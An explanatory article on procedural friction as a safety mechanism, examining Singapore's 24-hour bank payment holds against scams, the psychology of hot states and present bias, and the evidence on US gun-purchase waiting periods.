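# Deliberate procedural friction in institutions: waiting periods, second approvals and required consultation as safety mechanisms

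## What procedural friction is and the three forms it takes

Procedural friction is a delay, a task or a consent that a rule requires before a decision can take effect. Institutions work hard to remove such obstacles, but they sometimes add them on purpose. Several American states make a gun buyer wait before taking the weapon home. The United States military requires two authorised people to act together in work on nuclear weapons. An American agency that wants to issue a regulation must normally publish a draft first and take public comments on it. The people who set up these procedures expected that taking more time or involving more people would improve some decisions and prevent others.

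Singapore's banks offer a fast and a slow way to transfer money. Since March 2014, their customers have been able to use a service named FAST to send money to an account at another bank almost instantly, at any hour. Before that, a transfer between banks could take up to three working days, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Fast and Secure Transfers* (2026). The limit per FAST transfer was S$10,000 at launch, according to Electronic Payments International's *VocaLink launches Fast payments service in Singapore*, and is now S$200,000.

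On 15 October 2025, Singapore's large retail banks began to hold some digital payments for a day. *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025) sets out the rule, which covers accounts with at least S$50,000. If a payment would bring withdrawals over the past 24 hours to more than half of the balance, the bank holds or rejects it, along with every later payment from that account. Suppose a customer with S$100,000 sends S$40,000 in the morning, and it arrives in seconds. In the afternoon she sends another S$15,000, which brings the total to 55% of her balance, so the bank holds the second payment until the next day. It then goes through unless she has cancelled it.

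The older system's three-working-day delay came from the way banks processed payments. It may have given a few customers time to reconsider, but nobody had designed it to. The banks deliberately chose the 24-hour hold, applied it to one pattern of payments and left most others fast. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, compare such obstacles to speed bumps, which towns put on some residential streets but no one wants on all of them. The two legal scholars write mainly about websites and social media, and they treat friction only as a means to an end. Engineers sometimes come to the same view. In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle describe computer systems that look wasteful because they were designed that way, including a stock exchange that slows down electronic trades.

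### Time, work and other people

Clock-time friction is a required wait that lasts just as long however much or little work anyone does. Since March 2026, customers of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, have had to wait 12 hours to add a payment recipient or raise their transfer limit, changes that previously took effect immediately, according to The Straits Times' *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees*. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes laws built on this principle as a "temporal decoupling of choice and action", and lists gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption among the decisions to which governments apply it. A waiting period is a required wait before an act takes effect. Strictly, a cooling-off period comes after a commitment and lets the person cancel it, though banks and newspapers use the phrase for both.

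Effort-cost friction requires people to do work, such as filling in a form, providing evidence or making a trip. An online shop imposes a little of it by making customers scroll through the terms of a contract before they can press "I agree", and would impose more by asking a question to test whether they understood them. DBS plans to ask people who make high-risk transfers questions such as who asked them for the money.

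In independent-party friction, someone other than the person who wants to act must consent to the action or at least review it. For example, a bank employee may phone a customer and refuse to release a payment until the customer's answers make sense. Singapore has a much stronger version. Its Protection from Scams Act 2025 allows restriction orders on the accounts of people the authorities believe are being scammed, and the member of parliament who asked about the orders said victims had to apply for each withdrawal. The authorities use the power sparingly. Shanmugam (2026), in *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, counted 12 orders up to 15 February 2026, one of which they had already lifted.

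Real procedures mix these forms. The 24-hour hold is purely clock-time friction for a customer who waits, but a customer in a hurry can skip the wait by making more effort. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a notice from another large bank, directs such customers to one of the bank's cash machines, where they need a card and its PIN. Other banks may do the check by telephone or at a branch, which means an employee must also be satisfied. A procedure's name is therefore a poor guide to which part of it provides the protection, and the parts fail for different reasons. Cheaper labour, including the labour of AI systems, weakens a requirement to fill in forms but does not shorten a 24-hour wait. A second person adds little if she knows only what the first one tells her, or if she is not free to refuse.

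### Four routes to prevention

An obstacle can prevent harm by delaying a person until an impulse fades. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, argues that emotions tend to be short-lived, so almost anything that delays an angry or frightened person could serve as a remedy. People in a hot state, a passing condition such as anger, fear, craving or pressure from a fraudster, may choose what they would refuse a day later. Present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now, can have a similar effect. Elster adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the technology. Singapore's banks have since introduced one such tool, Money Lock, which lets customers put part of their savings out of digital reach, though customers may well use it more to guard against thieves than against their own impulses.

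New information may also arrive during the wait, which can help even someone who is already calm. For example, a buyer may hear that the seller has cheated others, or a legislature may see how a similar law worked in a neighboring jurisdiction. A wait helps in this way only if new information is likely to turn up or somebody uses the time to look for it.

A waiting period also gives someone other than the requester time to intervene. During the 12-hour wait for a new payee, DBS sends alerts to the account holder's registered contact details, so that if a thief made the request, the owner can report it. The owner needs the time to find out about the request, not to reconsider a decision made in a hot state. Much the same logic appears in public law. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Posner and Gersen, 2007) defends rules on when laws may pass or take effect partly as a remedy for poor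 deliberation and partly as a check on agency problems, in which legislators serve themselves at the expense of the people they represent. If a bill has to wait some weeks before it can pass, those people have a chance to notice it.

The last way friction can work is by making people with weak reasons drop out. The blogger thezvi argues in *Levels of Friction* that people often do something far less once there is a barrier, even one they could easily get over. The barrier screens people well if those who give up are mostly the ones who cared least or would have had to lie when questioned. But people may give up more because they lack time, money or confidence than because they lack good reasons, and a patient fraudster can outlast a tired applicant. Friction that keeps people from what they want or are entitled to, with no protective gain to justify it, is called sludge.

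It matters which route a procedure relies on, as a case in Singapore shows. The Straits Times' *'They said I had to appear in court'* describes a woman it calls June, who in February 2025 answered a call from a man claiming to be from her bank. He passed her on to a fake policeman and a fake official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, who told her that she was a suspect in a money-laundering case and must move her savings to a new account for safekeeping. Within three or four hours she had sent about half of the sum they wanted. She was about to send the rest when a DBS employee grew suspicious, phoned her and pointed out the flaws in the story. June thinks a 24-hour wait alone would probably not have saved her, because without the employee's call, and if she had told nobody, she would have paid when the wait ended.

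That is one person's guess about herself. The industry-wide hold did not exist yet, and the experts in the article include several of her bank's own staff. Still, her guess points to a condition missing from the argument from short-lived emotions. Fear fades if nobody renews it, but a fraudster can renew it by phone every hour. In 81.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in 2025, the victims moved the money themselves, so in most cases an alert to the account holder would have reached the person being deceived. A day's delay still gives such a victim more chances to mention the matter to a sister or a colleague, but the protection then comes from that person rather than from the delay itself.

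### Two errors, and what they cost

Every such obstacle lets some bad acts through and delays or blocks some good ones. Good acts are usually far more common than bad ones. A DBS official told The Straits Times' *Who, what and why* that broad controls affect all customers, although more than 99.9% of transactions are legitimate. Narrower controls also catch legitimate payments. *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (Gan, 2026) concedes on behalf of the government that a substantial number of the payments banks flag as suspicious are genuine, and that the hold has already inconvenienced honest customers.

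For a given rule, delaying fewer legitimate transfers generally means letting more fraudulent ones through. When a customer asked the banks to exempt transfers between a person's own accounts, Ong-Ang and Chew (2025) replied in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* that scammers have had victims move money between their own accounts before stealing it, and that a bank cannot verify who owns an account at another bank. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks' enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025) explains that, for similar reasons, customers may not avoid the hold by approving a recipient in advance, since a fraudster would talk them through it. Reducing both errors requires knowing more about each case, and DBS hopes to do this by asking its questions only where a transfer already looks risky.

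How much of each error to accept depends on what it costs. Let *p* be the share of held payments that are fraudulent, *s* the share of those that the hold actually prevents, *L* the loss that nobody can recover afterwards, and *c* the average cost of the delay to an honest customer. Counting only money, the hold is worth having if

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

As an invented example, suppose that 500 of a million transfers are fraudulent. The rule delays 400 of these, along with 9,995 honest payments, which is 1% of the honest total. Half of the 400 victims cancel and save S$20,000 each, so the hold prevents S$4 million in losses, or about S$400 per delayed honest payment. The hold is worthwhile if the average delay costs an honest customer less than this, even though it delays about 25 honest payments for every fraud. If the bank could recover nine-tenths of the money afterwards, each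 cancellation would save only S$2,000 and the break-even point would fall to S$40. If the bank could recover nothing but only one victim in ten cancelled, the break-even point would be S$80.

How easily an act can be undone therefore matters a great deal. If undoing it is easy, a right to cancel afterwards may replace a wait beforehand, with less inconvenience to people who were sure from the start. Instant payments are hard to undo. Banks try to recall stolen money, but Gan told Parliament that scammers may already have moved it through many accounts. Brazil's central bank has targeted transfers that are probably even harder to reverse. From 1 January 2027, crypto firms must wait 24 hours after a customer's deposit before making certain transfers to a foreign provider or to a wallet that only the customer controls, according to Payment Expert's *Brazil combats crypto fraud with 24-hour delay*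 (2026).

The same reasoning applies to laws. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* treats a new law as an investment that is partly irreversible, has uncertain returns and can be postponed, though postponing it means losing whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Fagan and Khan, summarising earlier work on the timing of rules, give four conditions that favour delay: the resources spent making the rule cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising, and its immediate benefits are small. A rule against a danger that is already hurting people does not meet the last condition.

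The formula depends on agreement about which decisions were mistakes, and better data will not remove this limit. With fraud, nearly everyone agrees on which payments were mistakes, especially the victims. People do not agree in this way about divorce or abortion, where a person delayed by the law may deny that her decision could have been a mistake at all. Counting how many people changed their minds cannot settle who was right.

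### Why prevention is hard to see

Prevented losses leave no record, so any estimate of them depends on an assumption about what people would otherwise have done. In September and October 2026, the Singapore police and four banks sent more than 27,000 text messages to over 15,000 customers. AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) reports the police and banks' own estimate that the operation prevented more than S$35 million in "potential" losses. Some of those customers might have recognised the scam without a message, or paid a week later despite receiving one.

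Comparing the years before and after a rule can mislead just as badly. Singapore's scam cases fell from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, the first fall in eight years, but whatever caused the fall was mostly in effect before the 24-hour hold. Cases had already dropped by 26% in the first half of 2025, while DBS introduced its own hold only in June and the industry-wide hold began in mid-October.

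A fall in an activity does not show that the rule stopped the right instances. If a waiting period cuts some kind of purchase by a tenth, the lost purchases might have been rash, or they might have been sensible ones by people who could not get a second day off work. The harm may also have taken another form. The Singapore hold does not apply to cash withdrawals, and in 2025 the police saw scammers persuade victims to buy gold bars and hand them over. Better evidence comes from comparing similar people or places with and without the rule, and counting the harm itself (deaths, stolen money, wrongful decisions) rather than transactions.

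Any procedure of this kind raises four questions: what it slows, how the delay could help, what the evidence shows, and who bears the burden. For the Singapore hold, the burden falls fairly clearly on honest customers who move large sums at short notice. The Association of Banks in Singapore told consumers to expect "some friction", and it advises those with a deadline, such as for a share purchase, to plan ahead or risk fees and charges for late payment. Customers with less than S$50,000 in an account avoid this burden but also lack the protection.

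## Why a delay can change a decision

People sometimes decide differently after a wait even though they have learned nothing new. Hot states and present bias are two possible explanations. Both can lead to a hasty purchase that the buyer later regrets, but they call for different remedies, because a wait can give a hot state time to pass without changing present bias.

### Hot states that fade

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, argues that hunger, pain, fear, anger and craving narrow people's attention to whatever would relieve them. These feelings are useful when moderate; hunger, for example, gets people to eat. When the feelings are intense, people act against what they see as their own interests, often knowingly.

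People also misjudge such feelings when they are not having them, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. A calm person underestimates how differently she will behave when she is frightened or in pain, and afterwards she may find her behaviour hard to understand. People also make the opposite error, though it is weaker. When they shop hungry, they buy more food, as if they would be just as hungry later in the week.

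Loewenstein describes a study of childbirth by the psychologist Christensen-Szalanski that shows the gap. Pregnant women made a non-binding choice in advance about whether to have anaesthesia. A majority wanted to avoid it, but most reversed their decision once labour began and they felt the pain. So did women who had given birth before, which suggests that experience had taught them little about how they would react. Loewenstein argues from the timing that people don't simply become more short-sighted as an event approaches. If they did, some women should have switched before labour started, but none did.

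Poor memory for feelings may be part of the reason. In a survey by the psychologist Morley, people thought back to a painful event. Some 59% could recall at least something of how the pain had felt, 41% could recall nothing of the feeling, and nobody re-experienced it. People also have trouble predicting how ownership will affect them. Loewenstein and Adler gave some people an object and asked what they would sell it for. They told others that they had a 50% chance of receiving the object, and asked what they would sell it for if they got it. The owners wanted substantially more. This could weaken cooling-off periods in which the buyer already has the goods at home, because she may find them harder to give up than she expected when she signed.

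If a strong feeling drives a decision, waiting should help, especially if the person gets away from whatever provokes it. Mischel's experiments with children fit this. Each child could ring a bell to get a lesser treat at once or wait for a better one. Waiting was harder when either treat was in front of the children, but easier when they saw a photograph of the better one. Loewenstein suggests that high-pressure sellers and con men insist on immediate action because they know that feelings subside.

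### Present bias

Present bias requires no strong feeling at all. Economists usually describe it with the beta-delta model, which Laibson used in 1997 to explain impulsive behaviour and procrastination. In this model a person values a series of outcomes as

*u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …)

where *u*₀ is what she gets now and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are what she gets later, with costs counted as negative. The ordinary discount factor *δ* shrinks the value of an outcome by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The factor *β* shrinks everything that is not immediate by the same amount, whether it comes tomorrow or next year. A person with a *β* of 1 has no present bias, and a lower *β* means a stronger one.

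Suppose a purchase brings pleasure worth 80 on the day of delivery and costs 100 some time afterwards. The buyer has a *β* of 0.7 and no other discounting. If she can have the item now, the pleasure counts in full and the later cost counts as 70, so she buys. If she must make a binding choice now for delivery next week, both lie in the future, so the pleasure counts as 56 and the cost as 70, and she declines. But if she has to wait a week and is then free to choose, the pleasure is immediate again and she buys.

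Another buyer has no present bias but is in a hot state, so she values the same pleasure at 120 today and will value it at 80 once she has calmed down.

| | Choice now, delivery now | Binding choice now, delivery later | Free choice after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Buys (80 against 70) | Declines (56 against 70) | Buys (80 against 70) |
| Fading hot state | Buys (120 against 100) | Buys (120 against 100) | Declines (80 against 100) |

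The present-biased buyer needs a way to commit herself early, while the buyer in a hot state mainly needs a chance to decide again later. Loewenstein thinks that a hot state has only a mild effect on choices about later dates, so an early binding choice might help the buyer in a hot state a little too.

The result for present bias also depends on what starts the waiting period. Many legal waits begin only when someone applies. When the present-biased buyer decides whether to apply, the pleasure and the cost are both still in the future, so she compares 56 with 70 and does not apply. The wait then acts as a commitment, even though nobody designed it as one. It does not have this effect if she applies for some other reason, or if the waiting period runs whether or not she applies.

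O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in 1999 that people who know about their own present bias may look for ways to bind themselves in advance. The people who most need to do this often seem unaware that they need to. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* describes experiments in two grocery delivery programmes, where people's advance orders differed substantially from their choices on the spot. About half accepted an offer to commit to their advance choices, but those whose choices differed most were less likely to accept. This fits Elster's remark that people rarely impose delays on themselves, and it is one argument for a compulsory rule.

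### Experiments that separate waiting from later delivery

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, designed an experiment that could separate these explanations, which is impossible in a study that simply makes people wait for a product. They paid 122 online workers $20 each to count the zeros in tables of digits, a dull job that took about a minute a table. The workers chose how many tables to do in the first of two hour-long periods and how many to leave for the second. Postponing usually meant more work, and doing the work early did not let anyone leave sooner. In the steepest version, a worker could do 40 tables in the first hour or 60 in the second.

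Workers who chose as soon as they saw the options, and then started at once, assigned an average of 30.4 tables to the first period. Those who saw the same options but had to wait an hour before choosing and starting assigned about five more, or 17%. The share of choices to do everything in the first period was also higher with the wait, at 73% compared with 46%. The beta-delta model predicts no difference, because when they chose, both groups faced the same choice between working now and working in an hour.

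The researchers also tested whether the workers who waited had privately made up their minds at the start and stuck to it. They had another group make a binding choice immediately for work that would begin an hour later. If present bias explained the result, this group should have done at least as many tables early as those who waited. They did only 1.25 more early tables than the workers who started at once, a difference that could be chance. The hour helped only workers who knew what they would have to decide. Another group sat through an hour without work but saw the options only at the end, and they chose much like people who had not waited at all.

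Imas and colleagues then repeated the main comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and conversation so that nobody could ask for advice. The wait raised early work by 14%. It improved that decision without making people more careful in general. Participants also answered three trick questions immediately afterwards, designed to catch out people who go with their first thought. Those who had waited got an average of 2.00 right, and the rest got 1.97.

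To explain this, the researchers draw on a theory by Gabaix and Laibson, in which people give later outcomes too little weight because they have only a vague idea of how those outcomes will feel. In a simple version, the weight is 1/(1 + *n*/*v*), where *v* measures how widely such outcomes vary and *n* measures how unclear the person's idea of the outcome is. If *n* equals *v*, a future outcome counts for half its value. If an hour's thought halves *n*, the outcome counts for two-thirds. A wait could then reduce short-sightedness even if no feelings faded. But the researchers only inferred from the pattern of choices that people had used the time to think. When they asked online workers how they had spent their free time, the answers included cooking, reading and watching television.

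The workers also showed some ordinary present bias. Imas and colleagues estimated *β* at about 0.91, so a later cost of 100 would count as 91. A bias that small changes only close decisions. The 0.7 in the example above is a much stronger bias. But estimates from an hour of counting zeros may not carry over to other choices. *Time Preferences and Food Choice* (Brownback, Imas and Kuhn, 2023) found that a two-question test of how strongly people favour the present predicted their food choices well.

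Outside the laboratory, the evidence for waiting is mostly favourable but harder to interpret. At a small grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Imas and colleagues gave 258 customers a coupon for flour whose value rose by one bag a day, from one bag to five. Among customers who could redeem it immediately, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day before the same schedule began.

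That is a large difference, but customers in the immediate group were already in the shop, while the others had to come back in any case. Trust may also have mattered. As Reddinger (2025) points out, only an immediate outcome is certain, so customers who took one bag today may have been cautious rather than impatient. Among customers who passed up the single bag, those who had faced the wait redeemed 0.73 days earlier in the schedule than the rest. The researchers attribute this to a difference in which customers remained, since those in the immediate group who held out had also had a night to reconsider. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a wait prevents the hastiest choices than that it makes people more patient overall.

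Other food experiments suggest that people choose healthier food when they know about a choice in advance. In DeJarnette's *Temptation over time* (2020), people chose between a banana and chocolate, and those who knew about the choice beforehand were 28% more likely to take the banana. In *Behavioral Food Subsidies* (2020), Brownback, Imas and Kuhn gave low-income American shoppers 30% off fruit and vegetables. Some shoppers learned about the discount in the shop, and others had to read about it on their phones 4 to 48 hours earlier. The researchers estimated that the discount alone added $5.11 of fruit and vegetables per trip and that the wait added another $1.46.

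Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2025) reported that healthy spending rose by 61% more than with the discount alone, but that figure combines the effect of the wait with the effect of letting shoppers choose between the fruit and vegetable discount and one on baked goods. Among shoppers without that choice, the wait added only $1.14, a difference that could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.34). In the 2019 round of the experiment, which tested the wait without the choice of discount, shoppers who had to wait completed an average of 2.56 of their four trips, against 3.04 for the others. Even this fairly light requirement seems to have made some people miss their discount.

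### How long a wait should last

Suppose that a share *p* of applicants are rash, that each rash act does harm *H*, and that hot states fade at rate *r*, so that after *T* days a fraction exp(−*rT*) of the rash applicants would still go ahead. Each day of waiting costs every other applicant *d*. The expected cost per applicant is then

*pH* · exp(−*rT*) + (1 − *p*)*dT*

Making the wait slightly longer prevents harm at a rate of *prH* · exp(−*rT*) per day and costs (1 − *p*)*d* per day. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

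*T* = (1/*r*) · ln[*prH* / ((1 − *p*)*d*)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of applicants are rash, each rash act does harm worth 100,000, and each day's delay costs every other applicant 10. If *r* is 0.5 a day, about 39% of those still in a hot state calm down each day, and the best wait is about 7.8 days. Most of the benefit comes early. The first day prevents expected harm of 393 per applicant at a cost of 9.90, while the eighth prevents about 12 and the ninth about 7, which is less than the day's cost.

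Misjudging the harm, *H*, has a limited effect on the best wait because *H* appears inside a logarithm. Doubling *H* lengthens the wait by only 1.4 days, while halving *r*, the speed at which people calm down, lengthens it to 12.9 days. But if *r* falls below about 1% a day, waiting achieves so little that the best wait is zero. Pure present bias does not fade at all, so the formula also gives a best wait of zero for it.

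The formula omits several factors. People who plan ahead can apply before they need anything, which makes the wait less of a burden, but someone who plans to do harm can apply early too. If half the rash applicants found another way to do the same harm, the wait would prevent only half as much, and the best length would drop to 6.5 days. A single figure for *d* also doesn't reflect the few people for whom even a one-day wait is dangerous. And the formula assumes that nothing revives the hot state, which is wrong if a fraudster keeps phoning.

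*r* is the hardest number to find. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how long a wait needs to be, or whether it loses its effect when people face it repeatedly. An hour was enough to change how people scheduled a tedious task, but we can infer little from that about how quickly rage or despair passes.

### When waiting backfires or misleads

Waiting for something can make people want it more. Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, offered students a chance of winning $50 in 3 days or $55 in 23 days. Students who had known about the options for 27 days before choosing were more willing to wait for the larger prize than students who chose immediately. Dai and Fishbach suggest that people find waiting unpleasant and justify it to themselves by valuing what they are waiting for more highly, which favours the larger prize. But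 when there was only one item, people who felt they had waited longer would pay more to get it sooner.

Legal waiting periods usually concern a single item or act, so the result for single items is the more worrying one. But people who pay for faster delivery might still give up the purchase, and Dai and Fishbach did not test whether they would. The effect was also stronger for things people buy for pleasure than for things they buy for use.

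A waiting period also doesn't guarantee that people will reconsider. In the experiments by Imas and colleagues, everyone had to make an active choice after the hour-long wait. Many real procedures, including Singapore's 24-hour hold, don't require one, so someone who has already decided can let the time pass without thinking about the decision again. A hot state may fade anyway, but a person who changes their mind still has to act on it. The experimental results probably apply best to rules that require people to confirm their decision at the end of the wait.

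A deeper objection is that the preference people hold when calm may be the mistaken one. The women who declined anaesthesia before labour were calm, but they were judging a pain they did not yet feel. Holding them to that choice would have prevented them from making a better-informed one during labour. The same could be true when a rule makes someone who asks for relief from suffering wait and reflect. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* addresses this problem by assessing people's welfare separately against their advance choices, their immediate choices and their unambiguous choices. Simply offering people the chance to commit made little difference on any of these measures.

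Lawmakers are usually calm when they write waiting periods, but the people who have to wait may not be. In the experiments in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, rested people underestimated how much visceral drives had influenced their own and other people's behaviour, and this error was hard to correct. Loewenstein likewise expects people to give too little weight to what others are feeling when deciding for them. If he is right, those who set waiting periods will tend to underestimate how hard they are to endure.

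## Waiting periods for buying a gun

A gun buyer in Maine can choose a weapon and pass a background check in one visit, but the dealer must wait 72 hours after they agree on the sale before handing it over. A New Mexico law passed in 2024 set the wait at seven days. In January 2024, before either law took effect, six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all firearms, and four more states had them for certain types such as handguns, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. Some states also require a permit to buy a gun, and getting one delays the purchase too.

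For a background check, a licensed dealer sends the buyer's application to the FBI, which searches its records for anything that bars the buyer from having a gun. This normally takes minutes, as *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains, and the dealer may go ahead with the sale if the FBI has not finished after three business days. Someone who is suicidal or furious at the time will pass if their record is clean. A waiting period serves a different purpose, which is to give that person time to calm down.

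A seven-day wait gives buyers time to reconsider, but it also gives the FBI longer to finish a slow background check. The police also get a chance to notice a buyer acting for someone who is barred from owning a gun. If deaths fall after a state introduces a wait, better checks may therefore explain part of the fall.

A wait should matter most for people in a crisis who don't yet have a gun, since someone who already owns one can use it. New Mexico's law exempts people with a permit to carry a concealed weapon, most of whom presumably own a gun already. A few days can make a large difference for a suicidal first-time buyer, because about 90% of suicide attempts with a gun end in death, according to *Waiting Periods*, a page by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. Guns account for less than 6% of suicide attempts but more than half of suicide deaths. Most people who survive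 an attempt do not later die by suicide, so someone who gets through the crisis without a gun will probably live.

It is less obvious why a wait would prevent many murders. A wait can directly stop only those that a buyer would have committed within days, using a gun from a dealer. To have a large effect on homicide, it would probably also have to make some people give up on buying a gun.

### The 17% estimate

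Comparing states with and without waiting periods reveals little about the laws' effects. In 2020, Wyoming had 20.9 gun suicides per 100,000 people, while New Jersey and Massachusetts each had 1.8. But *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* notes that states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns. RAND (2026), a research organisation that spent a decade reviewing studies of gun laws, links 60% of the variation between states in suicide rates to household gun ownership.

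Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, therefore compared changes. They recorded every change to state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014 and asked whether gun deaths in a state that changed its law then moved differently from gun deaths elsewhere. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. If gun homicides fell by 20% in a state that introduced a wait and by 5% in the others over the same years, the method would credit the wait with roughly the remaining 15 points. Their model was

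*r*ₛₜ = *α*ₛ + *λ*ₜ + *βW*ₛₜ + *γB*ₛₜ + *δX*ₛₜ + *ε*ₛₜ

where *r*ₛₜ is the logarithm of the death rate among adults in state *s* and year *t*. The term *α*ₛ absorbs whatever is permanently different about a state, and *λ*ₜ absorbs whatever changed across the whole country in a year. *W* is 1 if the state had a waiting period and *B* is 1 if it required background checks on dealers' handgun sales. *X* stands for other influences, including poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, and *ε*ₛₜ is what the model leaves unexplained. The effect of the wait is *β*.

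Luca and colleagues estimated that gun homicides fell by about 17% with waiting periods (*β* = −0.186), or 36 deaths a year in an average state. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 28%. Homicides without a gun showed no clear change, so there was no sign that killers had switched weapons. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors the model included.

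The homicide result held up in most of the researchers' checks, though it shrank in some. The fall in gun homicides was smaller, at 12%, when they let each state follow its own long-term trend in the full model, which included all the other influences. It was also smaller when every state counted equally instead of in proportion to its population, which suggests that much of the fall came from large states. The suicide result held up less well. In the full model with state trends, gun suicides fell by only about 1%, which could easily be chance, and suicides by other means rose by about 5%.

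All these estimates treat mandatory delays alike. Tennessee once made buyers wait 15 days and Alabama two, but the model gives both a *W* of 1. The study therefore offers evidence about the effect of having a waiting period, but little help in choosing its length.

### The Brady Act as a natural experiment

States may introduce a waiting period because violence is rising, or along with other measures that reduce it, which makes the effect of the wait itself hard to isolate. Luca and colleagues used a federal law to reduce this problem. The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act, which took effect in February 1994, required background checks on handgun purchases from licensed dealers and imposed a five-day wait so that local police had time to do them. The federal wait ended in November 1998, when the FBI's instant check replaced it.

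Congress required a waiting period, but many states already had one or had an instant check that made one unnecessary. Only 19 states, including Maine and New Mexico, gained a new waiting period as a result. Luca and colleagues compared these states with the rest between 1990 and 1998 and again estimated a 17% fall in gun homicides. They estimated a 6% fall in gun suicides.

The two 17% figures rely partly on the same data, because the 1970–2014 period includes the changes under the Brady Act, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The wait also began together with a background check in all 19 states. The model can separate their effects only because eight other states gained a check without a new wait, and because a few states, such as Arizona and Georgia, soon replaced the wait with an instant check.

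In the simplest model, which left out background checks and the other influences, waiting periods were associated with a fall of about 10% in gun homicides, which could have been chance. The fall became 16% or 17% once the model included background checks, which were associated with slightly more homicides, though that too could have been chance. For a state that gained both measures at once, the two effects add up to a fall of about 6% without the other influences in the model and about 14% with them. The larger estimate for waiting periods alone depends on a few states where the two measures did not change together.

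### From percentages to lives

Luca and colleagues also estimate that waiting periods were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 jurisdictions that had them in 2014, and that the remaining states could prevent another 910 by adopting them. The researchers calculated both figures by assuming that the average effect of past changes in the law would hold for every state, including states that differ a great deal from those that had changed their laws.

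The figure of 910 implies about 5,350 gun homicides a year in the states without a waiting period. Applying both ends of the confidence interval to that number gives a range of about 250 to 1,500 lives saved a year, even if the model is otherwise right.

### Why the studies disagree

In a 2000 study of the Brady Act, Ludwig and Cook found no clear effect on homicide but fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. They compared states subject to the Act with exempt states, while Luca and colleagues later tried to isolate the effect of the waiting period. Luca's team also classified 16 states differently. For example, Ludwig and Cook counted Pennsylvania and Tennessee as states with new waits, although both already had one. Including such states makes a real effect look smaller, because their buyers experienced no new delay.

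The economist Griffin Edwards and his co-authors found nearly the opposite of the pattern in the 2017 paper. They studied changes in state law from 1990 to 2013 and found no effect on homicides but a substantial fall in gun suicides, with no corresponding rise in other suicides, according to a summary by the University of Alabama at Birmingham. They estimated that about 600 more people a year would survive if the 32 states without a purchase delay adopted one, Medical Xpress (2018) reports. Luca and colleagues classify 34 jurisdictions as having no delay. With so few states to study, reclassifying even two can change the results.

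Koenig and Schindler studied purchase delays without relying on a change in the law. They used a surge in demand for guns that lasted about six months from late 2012, after President Obama's re-election and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. They found that handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases, and that homicide rates there were slightly lower over the same months than in states where buyers could take a handgun home at once. A buyer with a settled plan could have ordered the gun and waited, so the smaller rise in sales suggests that some people wanted a gun only briefly. Waiting periods would have to prevent purchases like these to reduce murders by more than a handful. However, states with delays may have reacted differently to the events of 2012 for other reasons, such as politics.

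Three more recent studies use different methods. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together, from the fifth year after each took effect. Arnold and Priestley (2025) looked at counties as well as states, and ICPSR summarises their paper in *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) concentrated on suicide.

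| Study | Gun homicides | Gun suicides | Suicides by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, main model with all controls | Down 17% | Down 7% | No clear change |
| Luca and colleagues, with state trends | Down 12% | No clear change | Up 5%, weak evidence |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady period | Down 17% | Down 6% | No clear change |
| Griffin Edwards and co-authors | No effect | Substantial fall | No corresponding rise |
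| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | Down 1% (from down 13% to up 14%) | Down 2% (from down 9% to up 6%) | Not among its main outcomes |
| Arnold and Priestley | – | Down about 5% | Total suicides down 2% |
| Hadah and colleagues | – | Down 12% | No sign of a rise |

The 2017 interval for the fall in homicides, 5% to 28%, overlaps with the 2024 interval, so both estimates are compatible with a fall of between 5% and 13%. But the 2024 model gives only a 53% probability that waiting periods reduce gun homicides at all, compared with 71% for gun suicides.

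Studies disagree partly because states introduced their waits in different years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that State A's wait cuts gun deaths by 10% in 1980 and by another 10% around 1990, as fewer guns come into circulation. State B introduces a wait in 1990, and its deaths also fall by 10%. A conventional difference-in-differences model partly uses State A as a comparison for State B. Because deaths are falling equally fast in both states, this comparison makes State B's wait appear to have no effect. The same flaw can distort estimates in other ways, depending on how effects develop over time. Newer methods try to avoid it by comparing a state only with states whose laws stayed the same.

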